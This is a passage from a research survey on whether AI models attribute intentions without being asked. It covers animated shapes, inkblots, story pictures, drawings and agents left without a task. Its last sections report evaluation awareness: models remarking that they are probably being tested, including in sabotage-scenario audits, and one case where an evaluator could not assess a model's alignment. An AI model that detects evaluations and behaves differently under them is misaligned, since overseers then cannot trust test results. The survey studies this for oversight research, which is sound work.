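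The averages look more like the second pattern. The models attributed more intention to the random clips than typically developing adults did (0.92 against 0.5), and far less to the mental-state clips. The adults' Intentionality scores for the two types of clip differ by 3.8 points, and the models' by 1.4. This gap is a better measure of sensitivity to movement than the mental-state score alone, because a model can't widen it just by using more mental-state language for every clip.

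Sixteen stills from a 20-second clip are more than a second apart. A triangle that edges forward, hesitates and shrinks back may appear in the same place in two successive stills, so the models could miss the kind of movement that leads a person to conclude it is scared. The models also had to infer that the stills showed one event.

#### Numbering the frames

To test whether this last step caused trouble, the researchers compared the numbered grid with a plain one. They counted how many of the nine models gave the highest Intentionality to the mental-state clips, less to the goal-directed clips and the least to the random clips, with no ties. None did so with the plain grid, and five did with the numbered one.

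This suggests that several models had been failing to read the order of events. But the average Intentionality score on the mental-state clips rose only from 2.25 to 2.31. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro ended up with the clip types in the right order because their scores for the other types fell, while their median for the mental-state clips stayed at 3. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus raised their mental-state median from 2 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the right order because a half-point change broke a tie. With four clips of each type, such small changes can easily move a model into or out of the right order, so the increase from zero to five models is less decisive than it sounds.

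#### Reversing time and removing the movement

The researchers ran two further controls on four of the models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3), testing each model once on each clip. In one, they reversed the order of the frames without telling the models. In the other, they replaced the grid with a single frame from the middle of the clip.

| Intentionality, Appropriateness | Normal order | Reversed order | Single frame |
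|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state clips | 2.65, 1.08 | 2.56, 1.06 | 1.96, 0.73 |
| Goal-directed clips | 1.96, 1.83 | 1.96, 1.67 | 1.98, 1.25 |
| Random clips | 0.98, 2.19 | 0.81, 2.35 | 1.48, 1.00 |

Reversing the clips barely changed the scores. The researchers think this suggests that the models pay little attention to the direction of time and may be matching familiar patterns of movement. The Intentionality scores are weak evidence for this, since Heider and Simmel's viewers also found plenty of intentions in a reversed film. The Appropriateness scores are stronger evidence. A coaxing scene played backwards should no longer look like coaxing, so a model that had followed the plot ought to lose points when the judges compare its description with the original script. The four models lost only 0.02 points on average, but their scores were already low, and the researchers ran each model only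 once per clip.

With a single frame, the models could see no movement, yet their Intentionality score for the mental-state clips was still about three quarters of its normal value. Some of this may come from what the frame shows, such as a triangle inside an enclosure, and some may come from how these models describe two triangles when told that they are from an animation. The mental-state clips scored only about half a point higher than the random ones with a single frame, compared with 1.7 points higher with the full grid in normal order, so the sequence of frames did help the models distinguish the two kinds of clip. About two fifths of the increase in this gap came from lower scores for the random clips, and the rest came from higher scores for the mental-state clips.

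#### Would real video help?

In a small check with actual video, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the nine models, describe three clips, one of each type, as video and in eight other formats. They chose the four-by-four grid because its scores were 85.8% similar to those for video and it needed much less processing. Scores for a sequence of 64 separate frames were 88.2% similar.

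For Intentionality alone, the grid's similarity to video was 85.2%, which means an average error of about 0.74 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This is larger than the gap of 0.59 between the nine models and the autistic adults. The similarity score also ignores the direction of the errors, so it can't show whether the models would have attributed more intention to a video. The choice of format clearly mattered, since the same sixteen-frame grid at full resolution was only 48% similar to video, and a grid of 64 small frames was 41% similar. Adding detail to the image did not reliably bring the descriptions closer to those for video, perhaps because the fuller images were harder for the model to read.

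#### Different models, different reasons

The evidence favours weak perception as the main explanation for the average, but that explanation fits some models better than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash had median Intentionality scores of 3.5 for the mental-state clips, 2.5 for the goal-directed clips and 2 for the random clips. It attributed intentions readily, even to triangles that were only drifting, so its difficulty was in telling the clips apart. Grok 4.3 had medians of 1, 1 and 0, with or without numbers on the frames. It may have seen very little in the grids or preferred a literal description, and its scores don't show which.

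AI assistants might well describe the shapes literally. "Describe what happens" can be a request for a factual report, and a cautious model may avoid saying that a triangle is afraid. Kim and colleagues found that safety training lowered models' ratings of how much mind natural things have, and the same training could affect how models describe triangles.

A low score can be misleading in people too. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* reports that people with schizophrenia who did poorly on explicit measures still showed signs of following mental states in their eye movements. Researchers have no equally simple measure for a language model, but they could ask it separate questions about the movements, such as which triangle moved first, whether the two ever touched, and where the small one was in frame 9. A model that gets these wrong can't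 be expected to recognize coaxing. If it gets them right and still writes "the triangles change position", the reason must be how it interprets or describes movement.

Another approach would be to remove vision from the task by describing the movements in words that don't hint at a purpose. Changing the characters would also help. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* replaced the triangles with stick figures that followed the same paths, and showed each version to a different group of students. If a model began to mention intentions once the shapes had arms and legs, its attributions would depend more on appearance than on movement.

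### Predicting where an actor will go

All these scores depend on what a model happens to write, a problem that a prediction task avoids. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward let infants watch a hand reach for one of two objects, then swapped the objects' positions. The infants expected the hand to reach for the same object in its new place, but had no such expectation about a lifeless thing that had moved in the same way.

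Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, made a version for adults and vision-language models. In half of the videos, a living actor such as a girl or a dog enters and moves to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushes a lifeless actor such as a ball, which stops near one of the objects. The screen then turns grey and the objects reappear with their places swapped. The viewer chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next, one with the actor at the same object or one with it at the same place. The question doesn't mention a goal. Treger and Ullman count the same object as correct for living actors and the same place for lifeless ones.

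The study tested 200 adults on one video each, and eight models on all 200 videos. The models received up to ten stills per video, at two per second. The last column in this table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each chose the same object for living actors than for lifeless ones.

| | Living actor: chose same object | Lifeless actor: chose same place | Difference in choosing the object |
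|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | -3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | -5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | -12 |

Treger and Ullman emphasise that most models did badly with living actors, although the eight models distinguished living from lifeless actors with an average accuracy of 98%. They conclude that the low-scoring models recognised a living thing but did not work out what this implied about its behaviour, much as the models in SimpleToM identified what Mary could not see but did not use this when predicting what she would do.

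This conclusion fits the four models at the bottom of the table, whose choices hardly depended on the kind of actor, but it is too negative about Claude Opus 4.6. That model usually predicted a return to the same place, which lowered its score on living actors, but it chose the same object for 37% of living actors and only 6% of lifeless ones. GPT-5.2 had the opposite tendency and chose the same object fairly often even for balls. Both models distinguished the two kinds of actor, and their accuracy on living actors alone mostly reflects whether they tended to choose the place or the object.

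Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from the adults with either kind of actor. In three of the four model families, the newer or stronger version distinguished the two kinds of actor much more clearly than the version it was paired with. The fourth family, Gemini, shows a similar gap between Pro and Flash. Results from older models are therefore weak evidence of how newer ones will behave.

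A system can succeed at this task without any concept of wanting, however, as Treger and Ullman's other experiments inadvertently show. They trained two networks, both built from the same pre-trained models, to predict where actors would go next. One also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor, with no information about what the label implied about movement. It learned to predict perfectly from 320 examples, while the network without labels reached only about 80%. Replacing the words with ones and zeros gave similar results, so the network did not need the word's meaning. A rule such as "things with this marker go to the same object" was enough. A vision-language model could use a similar rule about girls and balls, and so predict as if it attributed goals without representing any.

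A choice between two pictures also can't show what a viewer would have said unprompted. Treger and Ullman did ask both the adults and the models to explain their choices, and those explanations could be scored for intentions. For example, "She wants the cake" and "the girl went to the cake last time" support the same prediction, but only the first attributes an intention.

The task also differs from the triangles because a girl looks like an agent in a single frame, whereas a triangle seems like one only because of how it moves. Treger and Ullman describe an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon (2005) in which five-month-old infants watched a box start to move across a table by itself, and afterwards expected it to keep pursuing the same object. Replacing the girl with a self-moving box, and showing it to models as continuous video, would test whether they can infer a goal from movement when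 nothing about the actor's appearance suggests one.

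## Inkblots, ambiguous pictures and drawings

A still image has no movement from which to infer a goal, so if a respondent mentions a person or a wish, the idea must come from the shapes, the question or the respondent's own habits. For example, a photograph might show a ship's bow with two round anchor holes above a curved rust stain. A respondent could describe the shapes ("two dark holes above a brown curve"), a resemblance ("it looks like a face") or an action ("it's grinning"). Only a description like "it wants to leave the harbour" attributes an intention.

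Few studies have given such images to AI systems. Most of them measure whether a model reports faces or people, which is only indirect evidence of whether it attributes intentions.

### Faces in objects

Seeing a face in an object is a form of pareidolia, the perception of a meaningful pattern in ambiguous material. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) introduced a collection of photographs of objects in which people see faces. Face-detection programs trained on human faces did much worse than people at finding these faces, and further training on animal faces closed about half the gap.

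*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six small vision models on 400 faces from the collection that human annotators had classed as animal, cartoon, alien or otherwise not human. Each model had to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other", with "human" defined as "a human face".

The models also classified three control images made from each photograph: a piece of the background, the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the face's average colour. A model that responds to the face should label these "human" less often.

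| Percentage answering "human" | Face-like object | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face-like pattern and Qwen2-VL was not, although their results in the first column are similar. Qwen2-VL answered "human" just as often for the background as for the pattern, and always did so for a plain patch. SmolVLM rarely answered "human", but when it did, the image nearly always contained the face-like pattern.

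The wording of the categories mattered as much as the image. When the prompt listed only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11% of the faces and 17% of the backgrounds. Another version of the prompt included a warning that the image "may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With that version, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96% of the faces and for every plain patch.

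The two CLIP models pick the category description that best matches the image instead of writing an answer. The smaller one classified 86% of the shuffled images as human when the description of "other" was "none of the above". This fell to 22% when Chen and colleagues gave each category four descriptions, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for "other".

All these answers are forced choices. Chen and colleagues also gave the three models that write text 20 plain patches and 20 shuffled images, with the prompt "Describe this image in a few words". LLaVA-1.5 described the plain patches as walls and SmolVLM described them as solid colours, but Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 patches. It gave the same kind of description when it received no image. A model can therefore mention a person unprompted for reasons unrelated to the picture.

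The study reports no free descriptions of the intact faces, so it can't show whether the models would have mentioned a face without a list of categories. The models are also small and fairly old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The control images are the study's most useful contribution, because any test with ambiguous pictures could include them.

### Inkblots

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the ten standard Rorschach inkblots to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They asked "What might it be?", which suggests no agent, and then asked where in the blot the model saw what it had named and what made it look like that.

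Only GPT-4o gave usable answers to the standard question, so Csigó and Cserey gave Grok 3 and Gemini a prompt that began "Please respond as a human test-taker". A model that follows this instruction may mention people because it is imitating someone who would. With this prompt, Grok 3 recalled art projects "we did in school".

| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the ten blots | 15 | 10 | 20 |
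| Answers with human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Answers with any human theme | 7 (47%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

Grok 3 and Gemini hardly differ in the number of cards on which they mention people. The human themes that Csigó and Cserey list occur on five cards for Grok 3 and four for Gemini, compared with seven for GPT-4o. Gemini seems much less inclined than Grok 3 to mention people mostly because it gave twice as many answers.

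Describing human movement, such as two people dancing, is also not the same as attributing an intention, and Csigó and Cserey did not count attributions of wishes. They tested no people, but they cite a finding that 83% of healthy people give at least one answer with cooperative human movement, so it is ordinary to see a few dancing figures.

Each model was run once, so the differences in the table could also be due to chance. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT takes a Rorschach test and reveals its findings* describes an informal trial in which ChatGPT gave quite literal responses to five inkblots, pointing out symmetrical shapes. By contrast, GPT-4o described wizards and sacred scenes when Csigó and Cserey tested it.

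### Story pictures

Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) in the 1930s. It has 31 cards, most showing ambiguous scenes with people, and the respondent makes up a story about each. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) showed 30 of the cards to the models GPT-4o and QvQ 72B. They prompted the models for a story that included "what the characters are feeling and thinking".

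This instruction, which follows the one usually given to people, makes the test unsuitable for detecting unprompted attributions. The picture typically shows a person and the model is told to describe that person's thoughts, so a model that describes a wish is only following the instruction.

*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with the same limitation. Fifteen models each wrote 63 stories, three for each combination of seven cards and three wordings of the instruction. Four of the models then scored all the stories, including their own, from 1 to 7 on eight scales designed for people.

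The models averaged more than 6 for understanding the causes of people's behaviour, but only 4.9 to 5.5 for self-esteem, moral concern and the handling of aggression. These scores measure how maturely a story portrays its characters, not how readily a model introduces intentions.

The wording of the instruction had a detectable effect on two of the eight scales (p = .016 and p = .034), but with eight comparisons, results like these can easily arise by chance. All three wordings had the same meaning, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the instruction didn't mention thoughts and feelings. A researcher could find out by showing the same cards with the request "Describe this picture". The TAT also includes a blank card, which would serve the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' plain patches.

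Safety training may affect which intentions models report. Dzega and colleagues suggest safety training as one explanation for the low aggression scores, though they could not rule out a lack of ability. In the inkblot study, GPT-4o and Grok 3 each described one aggressive scene and immediately offered a harmless alternative, such as a ritual or a dance. So a count of hostile intentions could be too low even if a count of people is accurate.

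### Familiar pictures and new ones

These cards have been in use for decades, so a model may have learned the standard interpretations from its training data. Kundu and Goswami thought this was less likely because the TAT images are not widely available online. But in *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed one of the cards to Gemini, which named the test, gave the card's number and listed common interpretations. One was that the older woman in the picture represents the younger woman's future self.

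Gemini's reply also mentioned GenPT, the researchers' own project, which suggests that some of their earlier conversations had reached the model. Knowing about the project would have made it easy to guess the test, but not the card number. GPT-4o also showed knowledge of the Rorschach test.

Recognising a card doesn't prove that a model copied its answer. All three models in the inkblot study saw cooperation on cards III and VII, where people also often see human figures. The models may have responded to the same shapes that people respond to, or repeated what people have written about those cards.

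New images could separate these explanations, but no study described here compares new images with old ones. Wang and colleagues used image generators to make 28 new scenes and 13 new inkblots. They showed these images only to models playing assigned characters, and compared the results with those from questionnaires.

Their inkblots are also not entirely new or neutral. One prompt specified contours suggesting "a large, winged creature like a bat or moth", and the general instructions specified the style of Rorschach's original plates. The generator could have reproduced features of the old cards along with their usual interpretations.

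New inkblots, made by folding paper over wet ink, would avoid both problems. The researcher would mix them with the old ones and ask the same neutral question about each. If a model reported people mainly in the old blots, but human respondents reported them equally often in both sets, the model's answers about the old blots would probably come from memory.

### Reliability in people and in models

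Psychologists call inkblots and story pictures projective tests because they assume that people project their own concerns onto ambiguous material. Critics have long doubted that examiners can infer those concerns from the answers. Strochlic (2017) reports in *The Rorschach Test Is More Accurate Than You Think* that the Rorschach test became controversial in the 1960s, but takes a more favourable view of it. The TAT originally had no standard scoring system, and clinicians developed several competing ones.

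Drawing tests have the same problem. In the House-Tree-Person test, examiners look for signs of personality in drawings of those three things. *Reasoning Like Experts* (2025) lists, for example, a small or isolated house as a possible sign of insecurity. But examiners interpret details such as chimneys inconsistently, and *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy* (2025) cites a systematic review that found no uniform method for choosing which details to interpret.

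Scorers can disagree about AI systems' answers too, but researchers can avoid the doubtful step of inferring personality from those answers. They can count how many descriptions mention a person without a theory of what human figures reveal about the describer. Researchers who want to interpret the human figures can't simply borrow the theory used for people. Csigó and Cserey note that psychologists connect human-movement answers with bodily memories of moving, which a language model lacks.

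Wang and colleagues showed how unreliable the fuller interpretation can be. They had models play 15 characters with known levels of depression, and used three other models to infer those levels from the characters' answers to projective tests. They then repeated the tests after telling the characters to imagine a job interview or a confidential counselling session.

Kappa measures how well two sets of ratings agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For depression, kappa between the projective ratings with and without these instructions ranged from -0.20 to -0.07, compared with about 0.77 for a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues attribute the low values to the small sample. They emphasise that the projective ratings did not shift consistently towards healthier answers, but the same would be true of random ratings.

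The projective ratings matched the known level of depression for three to six of the 15 characters, depending on which model did the rating, and the questionnaire matched it for two. Random guessing among the four possible levels would match about four characters.

### Two ways for an AI system to draw

An AI system can draw with an image generator, a model trained on captioned pictures to turn written descriptions into images. If the generator gives the sun a face, this mainly shows which kinds of picture it associates with the words in the description. But a chat assistant may expand a user's request before passing it to a separate generator, in which case the picture reflects the tendencies of both systems.

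Alternatively, a language model can write drawing code, such as an instruction to place a yellow circle for the sun. An ordinary program turns the code into a picture and adds nothing. The sun has a face only if the language model writes code for the eyes and mouth, which it may even label. This method shows the language model's tendencies without the influence of an image generator. Some newer systems produce both text and images with one model, so the distinction between language model and image generator doesn't apply neatly to them.

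Neither method has produced much evidence. In a small addition to their inkblot study, Csigó and Cserey told GPT-4o to "Create an image of what you were thinking!" after it had interpreted each blot. The ten pictures it produced presumably illustrated what it had just written, so they add little to its verbal answers. Csigó and Cserey did not count the faces in the pictures.

The House-Tree-Person test would not be a good model for studying unprompted attribution, because the test-taker has to draw a person. The follow-up questions in *ArtCognition* (2026), which uses AI to interpret people's drawings, include "What might this person be thinking?" An answer would be a prompted attribution even if the drawing contained nothing unusual.

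#### The sun over a harbour

Mead found no faces on the suns that Manus children drew. A researcher could look for them in an AI system's pictures by asking it for "the sun over a harbour" 200 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the suns with faces. She could separately count things that perform human actions, such as a waving sun, but not a fisherman on the quay, because people do work in harbours. In this invented example, 30 suns have faces.

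She then checks the descriptions that the assistant sent to its image generator. For 24 of the 30 faces, the assistant had added "smiling" or "cheerful" to her request, which hadn't suggested a face. Those faces came from the assistant's language model. To test the generator alone, she sends it the original phrase 200 times and gets eight faces. If a service hides the expanded descriptions and offers no direct access to the generator, she can't tell which of the two systems introduced the faces.

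The eight remaining faces may only follow a picture-book convention. Illustrators seldom give lamps faces, so she asks for "a street lamp over a harbour" 200 times. If no lamp has a face, the generator has probably learned how people draw suns and has no general tendency to give things faces. She can't conclude that it never draws a face on a lamp, because a system that did so 1.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 200 pictures. She could also ask for "a photograph of the sun over a harbour", where the faces should disappear if they belong to a style of illustration.

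Her request must also not imply an agent. "Draw the sun watching over the harbour" would invite a face, and so would a standing instruction to make every picture friendly for children.

She could give a language model the same request and ask for drawing code. Plain suns would then be weak evidence, because a circle takes one line of code and a face takes several. Asking for a detailed picture would make the extra code matter less, without suggesting a face.

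Even if the system draws the sun smiling, that doesn't show that it has attributed an intention to the sun. The researcher could ask the language model that wrote the code to describe what is happening in its picture. "The sun is rising over the boats" would attribute no intention to the sun, whereas "the sun is trying to wake the fishermen" would give it a goal that her request had not suggested.

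## Observation of undirected activity and unprompted remarks

The methods described so far all begin with a request, even if only for a picture of the sun. Mead also watched children at play, when nobody had asked them for anything. Researchers can only approximate this with a language model. They can leave an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools) without a task, let two models talk freely, or look for remarks a model makes while doing unrelated work. In each case the model still receives some text from a developer or another speaker, and that text may suggest what it writes.

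### AI agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note a model wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The models could save and search their own notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and never wrote first.

Szeider used the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, to tell each model that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles and that an operator had started the system. The prompt ended with "Enjoy!" A model that then wrote that somebody had built it to explore was repeating these instructions, which also supplied the topic for any model that reflected on its existence in cycles.

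Seven of the 18 runs turned into practical projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 spent all ten cycles on an algorithm inspired by the scent trails of ants. In four runs the model experimented on itself, for example by predicting its own next action, and in seven it speculated about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always speculated about itself. Szeider attributes this consistency to training. The settings probably contributed too, because all six models ran with very little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike. But Grok 4 ran with the least randomness possible and still behaved differently each time, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

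Szeider classified whole runs and did not count attributions. The published extracts do allow some separation of what the models wrote about their surroundings from what they wrote about themselves:

| Model | About the operator or surroundings | About itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its environment consists of information, as distinct from hardware | It "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its notes before acting |
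| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its exchange with the operator might have a "win condition" | Its identity is more like "a jazz improvisation" than a ship |
| o3 | Ants find routes by laying scent that evaporates | It is satisfied with its own formula |

Gemini drew its distinction only after asking the operator about its environment, so the operator had helped. Opus's question about a win condition is a better candidate for an unprompted attribution of purpose, because the system prompt doesn't mention a game. But Opus had already been corresponding with the operator for several cycles, and those messages could have prompted the question.

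Models that speculated about themselves called tool failures "existential stress tests", whereas those with projects logged the errors to fix later. People run stress tests for a purpose, so the phrase may attribute an intention to whoever built the system. It may equally be a metaphor, and Szeider does not report any model attributing a failure to somebody's deliberate act.

The models wrote so little about their surroundings partly because they had hardly any. A child playing in Pere had boats, animals and weather to remark on, but these models had only a store of notes and an operator. A fairer test would give the model something to notice, such as an hourly log of a boat's position, without telling the model to read it.

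After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked the models to rate how much experience they had, from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Sometimes a different model took over the run and answered as if the earlier messages were its own. Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after its own runs but an average of 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. The free activity clearly influenced the ratings, although asking the question last kept it from influencing that activity.

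### Conversations between copies of Claude

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on how the model was tested, Anthropic describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given only a short opening, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and the copies commonly exchanged spiritual phrases, emoji or blank messages. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls being struck by how closely all the conversations followed the same pattern.

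These openings suggest less than Szeider's system prompt did, but each copy's message is a prompt for the other. In one conversation that Anthropic prints, the first copy proposes talking about "our experiences as AI models" and the second takes up the idea. Strictly speaking, only the opening message can contain an unprompted attribution. The later messages show how two identical speakers build on each other's suggestions. The length of the conversations also mattered. When the copies could stop, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual talk began.

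In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, Anthropic found that "consciousness" occurred an average of 96 times per conversation and "universe" 38 times. These counts can't show whose consciousness the copies meant. A copy could have been describing itself, as in "I may be conscious", or attributing consciousness to the universe, which would be animism. Phrases like "awareness recognizing itself" fit neither description because it is unclear who is aware. Anthropic does report that the copies almost never mentioned supernatural entities, such as spirits or gods.

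Claude also turned to spiritual language within 50 turns in about 13% of automated audits, in which another model tested it with specific tasks or roles. In one of these audits, Claude clearly attributed intentions to something other than itself, writing of "the system" that "It wasn't trying to control us indefinitely, but to grow us". Anthropic prints only Claude's side of this exchange, so a reader can't tell whether the auditor introduced the idea.

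This behaviour may be less common in later models. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports less of it than in earlier models. A behaviour that changes between versions more likely comes from a particular model's training than from something all language models share.

Anthropic also looked for emotional remarks in ordinary use. Among 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4, its screening tool flagged 0.55% for signs of distress in the model and 0.71% for signs of great happiness. These remarks, too, concern the model's own apparent states. They are rarer when people bring their own tasks than in conversations with no set subject.

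### Remarks that a situation is a test

While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic accidentally gave the model false theorems to prove. One stated that, for all real numbers,

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²))).

Claude found that the statement in its task fails when x, y and z are all −1, because the left side is then 18 and the right side is 0. It then wrote in its reasoning that "maybe the user is testing me", or that the statement might contain a typo. Only the first explanation attributes an intention to the user. The second was closer to the truth, because nobody had meant the task to be impossible.

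Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that its situation is a test. "This looks like a test" is a teleological explanation, and it usually implies that somebody wants to learn how the model behaves. This is the best-recorded case of language models attributing a purpose without being asked, and researchers normally know whether the attribution is correct. It has nothing to do with animism, because people really do set tests.

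*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces such remarks to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a retrieval task, the model suggested that somebody had inserted a piece of text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. The paper also cites later counts. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of safety tests. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that such statements rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

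Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, counted unprompted remarks about possibly being tested during simulated research work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human users and made up the tool results. The model under test received a detailed system prompt, coding tools and a research task that it could sabotage. When Sonnet 4.5 was itself under test, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

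Souly and colleagues counted broadly for these percentages, including hypothetical mentions and suspicions that somebody was trying to manipulate the model. A model that says "This user may be trying to trick me" is attributing an intention, but it doesn't necessarily recognise a test. Models often mentioned a test once and then carried on as if the work were real.

The difference between 80% and 26.5% for the same model shows how much the result depends on the situation and the counting rule. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion due to the task, as when a model doubts that any company would ask it to do such sensitive research, from suspicion due to the environment, as when it notices that a tool's output looks fake. Better software can remove the fake-looking output, but suspicion due to the task would also arise if a company really asked a model to do that research.

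Leaving out the system prompt doesn't make a situation neutral. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), explicitly telling models that they were in real use did little to convince them. With no system prompt, they indicated that they were in a test at least as often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that calling a situation hypothetical roughly doubled the signs of evaluation awareness in written reasoning. Researchers should therefore treat "hypothetical" as a cue, even though the word doesn't mention testing.

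Training may also lead models to expect tests. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about tests and oversight purely through training meant to improve its abilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examine this development in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Much of this capability training consists of tasks graded by a program. A model trained on little else might treat any self-contained problem as a test, much as a child who hears songs about a smiling moon might say the moon smiles.

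Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model had said so often that it was being tested.

### Asking whether a transcript is a test

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic study of this kind. As Li and colleagues summarise it, nine models judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

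AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models on 746 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

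A model can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Li and colleagues gave six models records of real work with coding assistants and asked two questions about each, allowing only the answers "evaluation" and "deployment" (ordinary use). On average, about half of the answers were "evaluation", although none of the records came from a test. The rate was 41% for records with Claude Opus 4.5 as the assistant, 53% for those with GPT models and 60% for those with Gemini models. These differences came mainly from the assistants' writing style and less from what the users had asked for.

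Volunteered remarks are much rarer than this in most of the counts above, even though those counts come from real tests. Part of the gap is due to the question. "Was the above conversation an evaluation?" introduces the purpose the researcher wants to detect. It also encourages the model to agree, and the forced choice leaves the model no way to express doubt.

Li and colleagues rely on AUROC partly because it is unaffected by suspicion that the question adds equally to all transcripts. Suppose a model answers five questions about each of four transcripts. It answers "test" once and twice for the two ordinary transcripts, and three and four times for the two real tests. Every test scores higher than every ordinary transcript, so AUROC is 1. If the wording adds one "test" answer to each transcript, the ordinary transcripts score two and three, and the tests score four and five. AUROC is still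 1, but a majority vote would now classify one ordinary transcript as a test.

The protection fails if the wording affects some transcripts more than others. If it raises only the less clear of the ordinary transcripts, from two "test" answers to four, that transcript scores higher than one real test and ties with the other, and AUROC falls to 0.625. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this effect, because that would require a question that doesn't raise the idea of a test.

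Different questions can also produce opposite answers about the same transcripts. On two collections of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 chose "test" 0 to 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark may contain a real software fault that somebody once needed to repair, even though the people who now set the task have a different purpose.

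A less suggestive approach would be to let the model finish its work, ask it "What did the user want?", and count the replies that bring up testing. The question still presupposes that the user wanted something, but this is safe to assume of a user, though not of a drifting boat.

Souly and colleagues used both methods on the same models and found that the two can rank models differently. When asked which of two transcripts was more likely to come from a test, most models did worse than chance if the simulated tasks were ordinary coding work. The best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models easily picked out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive. In some settings, the early Opus 4.5 was two to three percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but mentioned tests unprompted less than half as often.

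Counts of remarks also need a baseline from ordinary use, because a model that mentions tests equally often everywhere isn't recognising tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, reports that signs of evaluation awareness were about as common in simulated ordinary use as in real use, but the rate in traditional tests did not match the rate in real use.

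### Silence and internal representations

Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use when asked as an upper limit on its ability to do so unprompted, because a model that can't do this when asked is unlikely to do it unprompted. Volunteered remarks give a lower limit, because a model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it.

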